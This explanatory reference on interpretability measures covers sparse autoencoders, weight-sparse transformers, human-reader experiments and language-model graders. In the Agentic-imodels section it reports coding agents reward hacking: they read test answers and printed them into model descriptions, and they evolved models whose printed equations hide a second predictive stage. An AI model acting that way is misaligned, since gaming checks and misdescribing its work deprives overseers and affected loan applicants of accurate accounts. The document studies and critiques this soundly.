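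In blinded comparisons, people found an apparent meaning for clearly more neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary ones. But SoLU reduced performance until the researchers added a normalisation step after it, which rescales the layer's outputs. This step can amplify many small values again, so the layer can still pass on a concept spread over many neurons. The researchers found some evidence that this happened, and that SoLU may have made some concepts easier to see by making others harder. The share of neurons with an apparent meaning would not reveal this, because it doesn't account for concepts that have no neuron of their own.

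Later work has mostly left the network unchanged and trained a separate model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite its activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers usually judge the result by its sparsity, meaning how few items it uses at a time, and by how well the sum reconstructs the original activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, found that improving these two measures did not reliably improve results on more practical tests, such as whether the dictionary separates distinct concepts. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but clearly better at separating concepts, so a search that optimised only sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected it.

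### Making connections sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI constrain the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step, the software keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually, from all the weights at the start to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then take input from and send output to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept widely.

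Gao and colleagues measure the size of the circuit that a task requires. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they look for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that still lets the model reach a loss of 0.15. They freeze every other node at its average activation, so that it carries no information about the particular text. The score is the number of non-zero weights connecting the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks. Unlike the counts in EAGGA or CALM, it covers only the part of the model that one behaviour needs.

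Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another shows whether the mark is single or double. An attention head, a part that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

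Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for understandability, and they spent about one working day on each of three circuits to find out what it did. Their best evidence is a correct prediction of a previously unknown failure, which tests a description much more strictly than circuit size does. It comes from the circuit that decides whether a list of brackets needs one closing bracket or two. This circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The complete model did make that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

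However, Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they were among the simplest. The circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes that serve several purposes. Even in the bracket model, 283 other connections lead in and out of the six channels that the circuit uses, so Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They also consider freezing nodes at their average an imperfect test of whether the circuit reproduces what the model really does.

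Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes circuits smaller and the model better, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

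Gao and colleagues have therefore begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another trial, the effect was weaker. They call these results preliminary.

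One weight can take part in many circuits, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights have a meaning across everything a model does. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Understanding a whole model this way would still require reading millions of such explanations and working out how they combine.

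## Do people understand the models that score well?

Feature counts, path lengths and circuit sizes only help a search if people understand a model better when these numbers are lower. Experiments with human readers support this assumption for some tasks and not for others. A loan officer who understands the lender's model might predict its decision on a new applicant, notice when a decision is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. The officer might also merely feel that the model makes sense. These four outcomes don't always occur together, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

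### Predicting the model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and preregistered their hypotheses. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and subtracted $260,000. Both models gave nearly identical predictions, so differences between the four groups with a model came almost entirely from the presentation.

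For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other three groups with a model, which is a large effect. But those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same results. A lender that shows its officers a scorecard should therefore keep it very short, because the predictions of a longer one may be harder to guess than those of a model whose workings are hidden.

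In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, each for one set of inputs. Participants then said what the output would be after a small change to one input. The data were artificial, with two to five inputs, and a guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried.

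| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the changed input, participants did no better than chance with the neural network. Layout may explain part of the difference between models, though, because participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets. They could also fill in the worksheets for the original input but not for the changed one.

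Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach the prediction for one case, a measure that applies to all three families, unlike counts of leaves or coefficients. In their example decision tree, one case takes 17 operations over five levels, and another takes 32 over ten. People clearly took longer when there were more operations, and some needed over half an hour for a neural network. For trees, they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two families, and since every neural network needed more operations than any logistic regression, the data can't separate the effect of the count from that of the family. A search could use the operation count to choose among trees, but there is little evidence yet for using it to choose between a tree and a scorecard.

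Two other studies found similar results. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people predicted the acceleration and lane changes that a driving controller would choose. They were faster and more accurate with a tree, or with the same tree written out as text, than with a neural network. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of their study.

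### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Two models of the same size can take different amounts of time to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using rule sets in which each line gives some conditions and the recommendation that follows. The rules concerned the food preferences or medicines of invented aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether changing one input would change that answer.

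The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand so they could vary one thing at a time. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, three with food and three with medicines. The table shows how much each addition slowed people who answered correctly.

| Addition | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
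| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying a rule. A lender might define "stable finances" as "two years in the same job, or a homeowner with no missed payments". Each new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines, but its definition would add only one line to a simple count of rules. New concepts had a statistically clear effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, also found that new concepts slowed readers down.

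People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rule set defined a concept on a separate line and then referred to it by name than when it spelled out the conditions each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. An officer may therefore need more time to apply a model that has been shortened by adding intermediate concepts.

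None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think people took longer on harder rules instead of making more mistakes. The selection of participants may also help explain the result. The analysis included only 367 of the 900 people, because the others failed the practice questions or, in six cases, took more than five minutes on one question. A lender can train its officers until they pass such a test, but a refused applicant reading the rules at home may be more like the people who failed.

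The kind of question people were asked mattered at least as much as the rules they were given. In the experiments on length, deciding whether a changed input made a difference took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, while lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. The odds of answering correctly were a quarter or less of those for a prediction. Officers face a harder version of this question when an applicant asks what would have led to approval, so testing officers only on predicting decisions would overstate how well they can answer it.

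### Spotting the model's mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This flaw was visible to participants who could see the coefficients, but their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who couldn't see them.

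The gap was small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly $37,000. It appeared again in the second experiment, at about a third of a standard deviation. The number of features made no clear difference to this outcome in the first experiment, so choosing the model with fewer features would not have helped people catch the error.

In a third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they heard anything about a model. This time, those who saw the coefficients corrected the mistake about as well as the others. The researchers suspected that coefficients distract people from the apartment itself, and that writing down an estimate first makes them look at it properly. To test whether coefficients are distracting, they ran an experiment on 800 more people, half of whom saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

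Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again gave estimates closer to the inflated prices, by about a third of a standard deviation for each of two unusual apartments. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one apartment and shrank to about 0.16 standard deviations for the other, so the evidence that the warning removes the problem is good for the first but weak for the second. The warning also improved people's estimates overall.

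The lender could flag files with unusual combinations of facts and ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the model's output. Neither remedy changes the model, so neither would affect a measure of its complexity, and a search that evaluates only the model can't find them.

### Deciding better with a model

Readable models might still be worthwhile if people used them better. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants with any of the four versions of the model estimated prices much more accurately than those without one. They would have done even better by copying the model's prediction, so a display that led people to follow it more closely would have improved their estimates.

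The short, visible model did not have this effect. Participants who saw it deviated as much from its predictions as those who had the hidden eight-feature model. The first experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of $50,000 with 80% probability, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The second experiment gave the same result.

The third experiment used a different measure, the weight of advice. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the person's final estimate, it is

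$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1,000,000 and revises the estimate to $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure distinguishes people who changed their minds from people who happened to agree with the model from the start. The weight again did not differ significantly between the short, visible model and the long, hidden one.

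Final accuracy was also similar across the presentations, except that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst in the first two experiments. If the lender wants its officers to overrule the model only when it is wrong, these results give little reason to expect a shorter scorecard to help. But the lender actually requires officers to be able to explain refusals, and the results are less discouraging for that because it depends more on working out what the model does. All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of model, and experienced officers may behave differently.

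### Finding a model convincing

In these experiments, people's confidence in a model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the short, visible model were about a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the long, hidden model were in theirs. But they did not follow it more closely, and the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

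Lage and colleagues found closer agreement between feelings and performance. Their participants rated rule sets with more lines, longer recommendations or more new concepts as harder to use, which broadly matched their response times. Lage and colleagues point out that payment may partly explain this agreement, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner and so have a reason to dislike anything slow.

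A model can also be easy to use without being convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if people are likely to accept it. To test whether short rules are more plausible, they collected 1,002 judgements from 258 people on 158 pairs of rules. The rules in each pair reached the same conclusion and covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the first rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell alone, and the second used four facts about its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

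The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the difference in rule length and people's preference. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people preferred the longer rule. The last column comes from a second experiment, which included only people who had shown they understood "and" to mean that all the conditions must hold.

| Subject | First experiment | After the check on "and" |
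|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 | not tested |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | not tested |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Shorter rules were not more plausible in any of the four subjects, and longer rules were clearly more plausible in two. The check on "and" matters because some people read "friends and colleagues" as everyone in either group, which makes a longer rule seem to cover more cases. With the check in place, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, so misreading "and" can't fully explain it.

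A third experiment showed that people also neglect the amount of evidence. Participants saw how many films each rule covered and what share of them it classified correctly. One rule was right for 52% of 995 films and another for 53% of 55 films. The first percentage is a far more reliable estimate, but people generally preferred rules with higher percentages and ignored the number of films. An officer choosing between explanations could easily make the same mistake, especially since longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely.

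Whether people prefer larger or smaller models may depend on how well they know the subject. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment contracts, which they were expected to know about, but smaller models easier when it was contact lenses. They also cite Kononenko (1993), in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display of how every available fact counted for or against a conclusion. Experienced loan officers might likewise distrust a three-line model that ignores most of an applicant's file.

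That would be a good reason to ask officers what they want to see, but not to maximise how convincing the explanation is. Participants in the plausibility experiments did not know which rule was right, because the researchers had chosen topics that participants would be unable to judge. A search that rewarded plausibility could therefore add conditions that reassure people but contribute nothing to the decision.

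### Letting readers steer the search

If no single count matches understanding on every task, a search could measure readers directly. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did this with the time people take to work out a model's output. For a model $M$ and a case $x$, the score is

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; T_{\max} - \bar{T}(x, M)\big)$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the readers' average time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. If the cap is 60 seconds and readers take 20 seconds on average, the score is 40. Averaging over a sample of cases gives the score for the model.

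They treat this score as a prior, a preference among models that applies before looking at the data, and combine it with how well each model fits the data. In practice they only consider models above an accuracy threshold, and all of these count as fitting equally well. Accuracy is then a constraint and reading time the objective. The search has three stages:

1. Train many different models and discard those below the accuracy threshold. No readers are needed for this.
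2. Measure reading times for one model, then use a Gaussian process to predict the times for the others from their similarity to it.
3. Test the model with the lowest value of $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ is its predicted time, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ is usually 1. Update the predictions and repeat.

Suppose the Gaussian process predicts 20 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 2, and 23 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction gives 18 and 17. The readers get the second tree next because its value is lower. Its predicted time is longer, but that prediction is much less certain.

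Lage and colleagues first tested the search without people, using one of four counts, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, in place of the readers' true preference. The best model by one count sometimes ranked far down by another, so optimising the wrong count could lead to a poor choice. Measuring the right count on a few cases led to better models than measuring the wrong one on many. The search also found better models than picking the same number of models at random.

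These simulations support the method, but they leave out the largest difficulty, which is that readers differ from each other and from day to day, while a count doesn't vary. In the experiments with people, machine learning researchers were the readers, and their times showed trends towards different counts on different datasets, which is some evidence against using one count everywhere. The experiments don't establish how much faster a typical reader could use the selected models, and Lage and colleagues did not report accuracy on held-out data.

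If the loan officers test only ten of a hundred candidates and the Gaussian process predicts the rest, they spend 50 hours instead of the 500 estimated earlier. Lindauer and colleagues accept that involving people takes time, but argue that good automation can compensate. Precise measurements are still expensive, though. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used about 250 people per presentation in their first experiment and paid each of them $2.50. At that rate, testing a hundred candidates would take about 25,000 people and $62,500. Language models would cost less than human readers, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these models can predict a classifier's outputs well while making little use of the explanation.

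A neural network can also score better on reading time without being easier to read. Nobody can read the network directly, so readers see a local explanation of one case, in the form of a small decision tree. If the network gives the same output everywhere near that case, there is no tree to fit, and the method gives the case the maximum score without testing it on readers. With a cap of 60 seconds and an average score of 40 on the cases that readers see, a network with half its cases near a decision boundary scores 50. If only a tenth of its cases are near a boundary, it scores 58, even though people read its explanations no faster.

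### Fitting a formula to readers' answers

A cheaper alternative is to test readers once, fit a formula to the results and let the search use the formula. The rule-set experiments of Lage and colleagues (2019) already provide the material for one. For the medicine rules, the regression on length gives

$$\text{seconds} = \text{constant} + 1.17 \times \text{lines} + 2.35 \times \text{terms per recommendation}$$

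with a further allowance for the type of question. A search could compute this for millions of candidates at no extra human cost. It would accept up to two more lines to remove one term from each recommendation, a trade-off that comes from measured reading times instead of a programmer's guess.

But the formula is a new measure, so its construct validity needs testing. It covers only rule sets with two to ten lines and either two or five terms per recommendation, and a search may well propose one with forty lines. It also adds no penalty for complicated conditions, because the experiments on length varied only the recommendations. A search that minimises the formula could remove a line by merging two rules under a long chain of "and" and "or", which might take much longer to read than the line it removed.

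Even within the tested range, the winner's predicted reading time tends to be too low, for the same reason that a winning model's validation score is too good. So the formula can fit the original answers well and still be badly wrong about the winner.

The lender would therefore need a second group of readers who had no part in fitting the formula. They should read some models that the search selected and some that it rejected, without knowing which is which, and answer the questions that applicants ask. If the selected models are no easier to explain, the lender has to revise the formula and test it again on new readers.

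## Language models as judges of explainability

A language model can answer questions about a printed model in seconds, so a search can test how well a reader understands every candidate instead of counting its parts. Singh and colleagues built Agentic-imodels, the coding-agent search from the start of this reference, around such a test. Testing one candidate takes 43 language model calls and about 45,000 tokens.

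Singh and colleagues designed the test for AI agents and leave open how well it measures what people understand.

### How Agentic-imodels scores a candidate

Each candidate in this search is code that builds a regression model. To score its accuracy, the software fits it afresh to each of 65 public datasets, mostly of real measurements, with at most 1,000 rows and 50 features each. It then ranks the candidate's error against those of the other models. The average rank runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A rank does not show how large the differences in error are, so a model only slightly worse than many others can still rank poorly.

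To score explainability, the software fits the candidate to artificial data generated from a known formula and prints the fitted model as text. A language model, GPT-4o, then answers a question using only that text. The score is the share of tests passed.

The 43 tests used during the search vary a lot in difficulty. Across all the models, GPT-4o found the most important feature 97% of the time, but it could work out a prediction that depended on twelve features only 24% of the time. A refused applicant would want to know what input would produce a given output, and GPT-4o found this 25% of the time. Only two of the 43 tests involve finding such an input, so a candidate model could fail both and lose less than five percentage points.

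Singh and colleagues also wrote 157 held-out tests, which they used only after the search. These include 26 on finding an input for a given output, with pass rates between 24% and 64% depending on the type of question.

### What the search found

The runs used Claude Code or Codex as the coding agent and produced 467 new models. The table compares seven of them with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tabular data. The scores come from the held-out tests.

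| Model | Accuracy rank | Score | What makes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 | A pretrained neural network |
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | An equation plus a hidden EBM |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 0.71 | A blend of three models; the printed equation is separate |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | A sum of curves plus a hidden random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Boosted trees; the printed formula is separate |
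| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | A short formula with rounded coefficients |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 0.58 | 0.73 | A linear model with up to eight features |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | A decision tree with four leaves |

HingeEBM is almost as accurate as TabPFN by rank, and GPT-4o passes four times as many tests on it. But the four new models with the best ranks in the table all use something in their predictions that their descriptions leave out. The best rank among the simpler designs is 0.48.

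The agents usually kept descriptions short with fixed limits, such as a maximum tree depth or number of features. Older readable models, such as the EBM, print descriptions that grow with the data, and these models did badly on the tests.

Singh and colleagues retested 41 of the models with two other language models to check whether the scores depended on the grader. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the original GPT-4o scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5's had a correlation of 0.85. GPT-5.4 was stricter because it declined to answer when the description did not contain the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the scores of TabPFN and the EBM fell to about zero, and HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50.

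Another full search used GPT-5.4 as the grader. It favoured different designs, many of them plain linear models. The best design scored 0.73 on the held-out tests, compared with 0.69 for ordinary linear regression, which had the same accuracy rank. The difference is about six tests out of 157, so the large gains in explainability from the GPT-4o searches may be due in good part to the grader.

The graders rank the models in a fairly stable order, though the gaps between the models vary from grader to grader. But every grader reads the same description, and none can notice that it is wrong about the model that makes the predictions.

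### Descriptions that contain the answers

Some models scored high on the 43 tests and much lower on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues read the descriptions of these models and often found the test answers written into them. If a test requires the prediction at $x_0 = 2$, for example, the code can print a line with the right number, and the grader only has to copy it. This was most common in the run with Codex at its highest effort setting. The agents could do this because they could read the questions and expected answers.

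The held-out tests expose this trick because they use different questions. Singh and colleagues removed the models with the largest gaps between the search score and the held-out score, and report a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores for the rest, which they call strong. This means the search score accounts for about 42% of the variation in the held-out score. The correlation is also somewhat inflated, because removing the points furthest from a line makes the rest fit it better.

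Similar questions could also have very different results. The graders passed the search's test on naming the features with a negligible effect 87% of the time, but the held-out tests on naming the one feature with no effect only 7% of the time. The tests used different data, so the wording may not be the reason. Either way, a lender could not assume that a good score on one question would carry over to a similar one.

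Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the tests behind an interface that returns only the score. That would make recitation much harder but would not help with the second failure.

### An equation that leaves out part of the model

HingeEBM predicts in two stages. The first is a linear model with added hinges, functions such as $\max(0, x - t)$ that stay at zero up to a point $t$, called a knot, and then rise in a straight line. If this stage leaves more than about 10% of the variation unexplained, the software fits an EBM to the remaining errors. The prediction is then the sum of both stages, but the printed description covers only the first.

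The software simplifies even the first stage when printing it. It treats each hinge $\alpha \max(0, x - t)$ as active everywhere, adding $\alpha$ to the feature's slope and $-\alpha t$ to the constant. The printed equation is therefore linear and matches the first stage only above the highest knot.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with 300 cases generated from the formula

$$y = 2x_0 + 0.5x_1 + f(x_2) + \text{noise}, \qquad f(x_2) = \begin{cases}1.5x_2 & \text{if } x_2 > 0\\ 0.3x_2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

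HingeEBM prints this description of its fitted model:

$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

At $x_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the equation gives 4.92 and the true formula, without noise, gives 5. At $x_2 = -2$, with the other inputs unchanged, the equation gives

$$1.9688 - 3.0702 - 0.1190 = -1.22$$

while the true formula gives $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this error is almost nine times as large as the typical noise. Singh and colleagues describe the printed slope of 1.54 as an approximate average effect of $x_2$, but it is really close to the slope above zero and about five times the slope below it.

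They do not publish the deployed model's prediction for this input, but they say that the hidden EBM captures the change in slope, so the prediction should be much closer to 1.4 than to −1.22. Suppose $y$ is a risk score and the lender refuses anyone above zero. If the deployed model predicts about 1.4, it refuses this applicant, but an officer who works through the printed equation gets −1.22, which should have led to approval.

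The description's heading, "Ridge Regression", is also wrong. The model's first stage uses the lasso, a different method, and its second stage is an EBM.

SmoothAdditiveGAM, another model from the search, prints a longer but more accurate description. The model adds up one curve per feature and has no hidden second stage. It prints a slope for each feature whose curve is nearly straight and a table of values for any other. For the same data, it prints slopes for $x_0$ and $x_1$ and a table for $x_2$. At the difficult point, the description gives $1.8974 + 0.5368 - 0.9201 = 1.51$, close to the true 1.4. But this description is also headed "Ridge Regression", although the software built the curves from 200 small trees.

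Different runs arrived at the hidden stage independently. One printed a linear equation but added 60% of a random forest's correction to the predictions, and later runs produced HybridGAM, which works the same way. This suggests that the scoring rewards hiding a stage. Singh and colleagues present it as a design pattern in which the agent optimises the display separately from the predictor. They use "reward hacking" only for the recited answers.

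### Comparing the description with the deployed model

Judging from the design, the scoring rewards a hidden stage because it measures explainability on artificial data and accuracy on other datasets. When the artificial data come from a linear formula, HingeEBM's first stage explains nearly everything, so the software adds no EBM and the printed equation is almost exactly right. On a dataset of house prices, the first stage may leave a lot unexplained. The software then adds an EBM, which improves the accuracy score but doesn't appear in any description that the grader reads. The 157 held-out tests don't solve this problem, because they use artificial data too.

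A lender needs an accurate description of the model fitted to its own data, and it can test for that directly. Let $f$ be the deployed model and $g$ the function in the printed description. On $n$ real applicants who played no part in the search, the software computes

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction. A value of 0 means that the description reproduces every prediction. If the description is an equation, the comparison takes a few lines of code and no language model. If it is a list of rules in ordinary words, a language model can translate it into code once, without access to the fitted model, and the software can run that code on thousands of applicants.

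The search could then reject any candidate with a $D$ above some limit, but an average can hide large errors for a few people. Suppose the description is exact for 950 applicants and wrong by 2.62, as in the example, for the other 50. If the predictions have a variance of 9, $D$ is only 0.04, so the lender should also limit the share of applicants for whom the description and the model lead to opposite decisions.

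An even simpler solution is to use $g$ for the accuracy score as well, so that a hidden stage would not improve a candidate's score. The lender would then deploy exactly what the search printed. Judging by the table, this would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, but the lender would at least know by how much.

### Do the evolved models help agents?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the models were useful in practice. They used BLADE, a benchmark in which an agent analyses a dataset to answer a research question. A language model graded the answers for correctness, completeness and clarity by comparing them with analyses by human experts. The table shows the average scores over 13 datasets.

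| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Nearly every dataset contributed to these gains. Prompts that recommended one of two older packages of readable models changed the averages by between −2.4% and +3.4%, so telling agents to use some readable model can't explain the gains. The weakest agent gained the most, and the strongest had little room to improve.

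The gains are large, but they don't validate the explainability score. Singh and colleagues cite a strong correlation between held-out scores and downstream performance to argue that the score captures something useful. The BLADE experiment can't establish such a correlation, because it gave agents the whole package of evolved models and compared it with other packages. Testing the claim would require giving agents one model at a time and checking whether models with higher scores lead to better analyses. The correlation of 0.65 is between two sets of explainability tests, so it isn't evidence about the quality of an analysis.

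Agents may also have benefited from a good summary of the data rather than from understanding the model. On a dataset about mortgage applications, HingeEBM's printed coefficients drew attention to a small effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6. Such a summary can help an agent study the data even if it misdescribes the deployed model, but a loan officer has to tell an applicant why that particular model refused the loan.

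### Predicting outputs without the explanation

The features in the artificial data have names like $x_0$ and $x_1$, so a grader has to get its answers from the description. When the subject is familiar, a language model can often guess them. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *ConSim*, which used language models to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography.

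The explanations consisted of concepts, which are patterns in the classifier's internal activations. The simulator, which is the language model that stands in for a human reader, saw each concept as a few words that activate it strongly, along with its importance for each class. The test had three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class.
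2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs and sometimes the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, without explanations, because an explanation of an output could give the output away.

The score is the share of new texts for which the simulator's prediction matches the classifier's output. Running 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about seven dollars. The methods for finding concepts ranked in similar orders under three simulators, with the same method first each time. However, Poché and colleagues admit that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking.

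They also noticed that explanations made no clear difference when the simulator could see the real class names. They suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With these labels, explanations clearly helped.

In their 2026 work on the method's limits, Poché and colleagues tested both versions more thoroughly, with four newer simulators. Given only the task description and the real class names, with no examples or explanations, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was right on half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. The simulators that scored above 0.7 must therefore have matched more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because both misread the same ambiguous texts.

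Explanations usually added only one to three percentage points for three of the simulators, and lowered the scores of the fourth, which was the weakest. The quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. Two methods had the same average score, 0.712, on the task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while the other listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it.

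Film reviews are the clearest case. Given only the class names, every simulator correctly labelled more than 90% of the reviews as positive or negative, but the simulators agreed with the classifier on only about half of them. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of simulating the classifier. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

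Neutral labels cause a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only concepts are the class names, so that its explanation of "Class_0" is "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it tells the simulator what the label stands for, so the simulator can classify the texts on its own. The baseline scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. With real class names, it was no better than no explanation. The recited answers in Agentic-imodels also raised the score without explaining anything.

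These results don't rule out that simulators sometimes use explanations. The gains were clearest on a set of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator is less likely to guess correctly. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models might follow explanations better.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on many cases that the classifier gets wrong, and on new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge. They also advise including a baseline that only leaks the labels, and using several simulators, preferably strong ones, with separate results for each. Finally, they recommend running enough repetitions for stable estimates and reporting the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance.

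The first recommendation is especially important for a lender that uses a language model to test a scorecard. Even without reading the scorecard, a language model will probably answer yes when asked whether the lender's model refuses an applicant with three missed payments. The lender could ask every question twice, with and without the scorecard, and count only the improvement. It should also include applicants for whom the lender's model makes a surprising decision, because an officer most needs the scorecard in those cases.

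### Judging explanations that agents write

Agents can also write explanations, which someone then has to check. A common test is whether the agent reaches the same conclusions as published research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) applied this test to an agent that runs experiments to find what each part of a known circuit in a language model does. On six tasks that researchers had already analysed, the agent's explanations agreed fairly well with theirs. However, a simpler system did about as well after a single reading of a fixed set of results, and Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison with published research.

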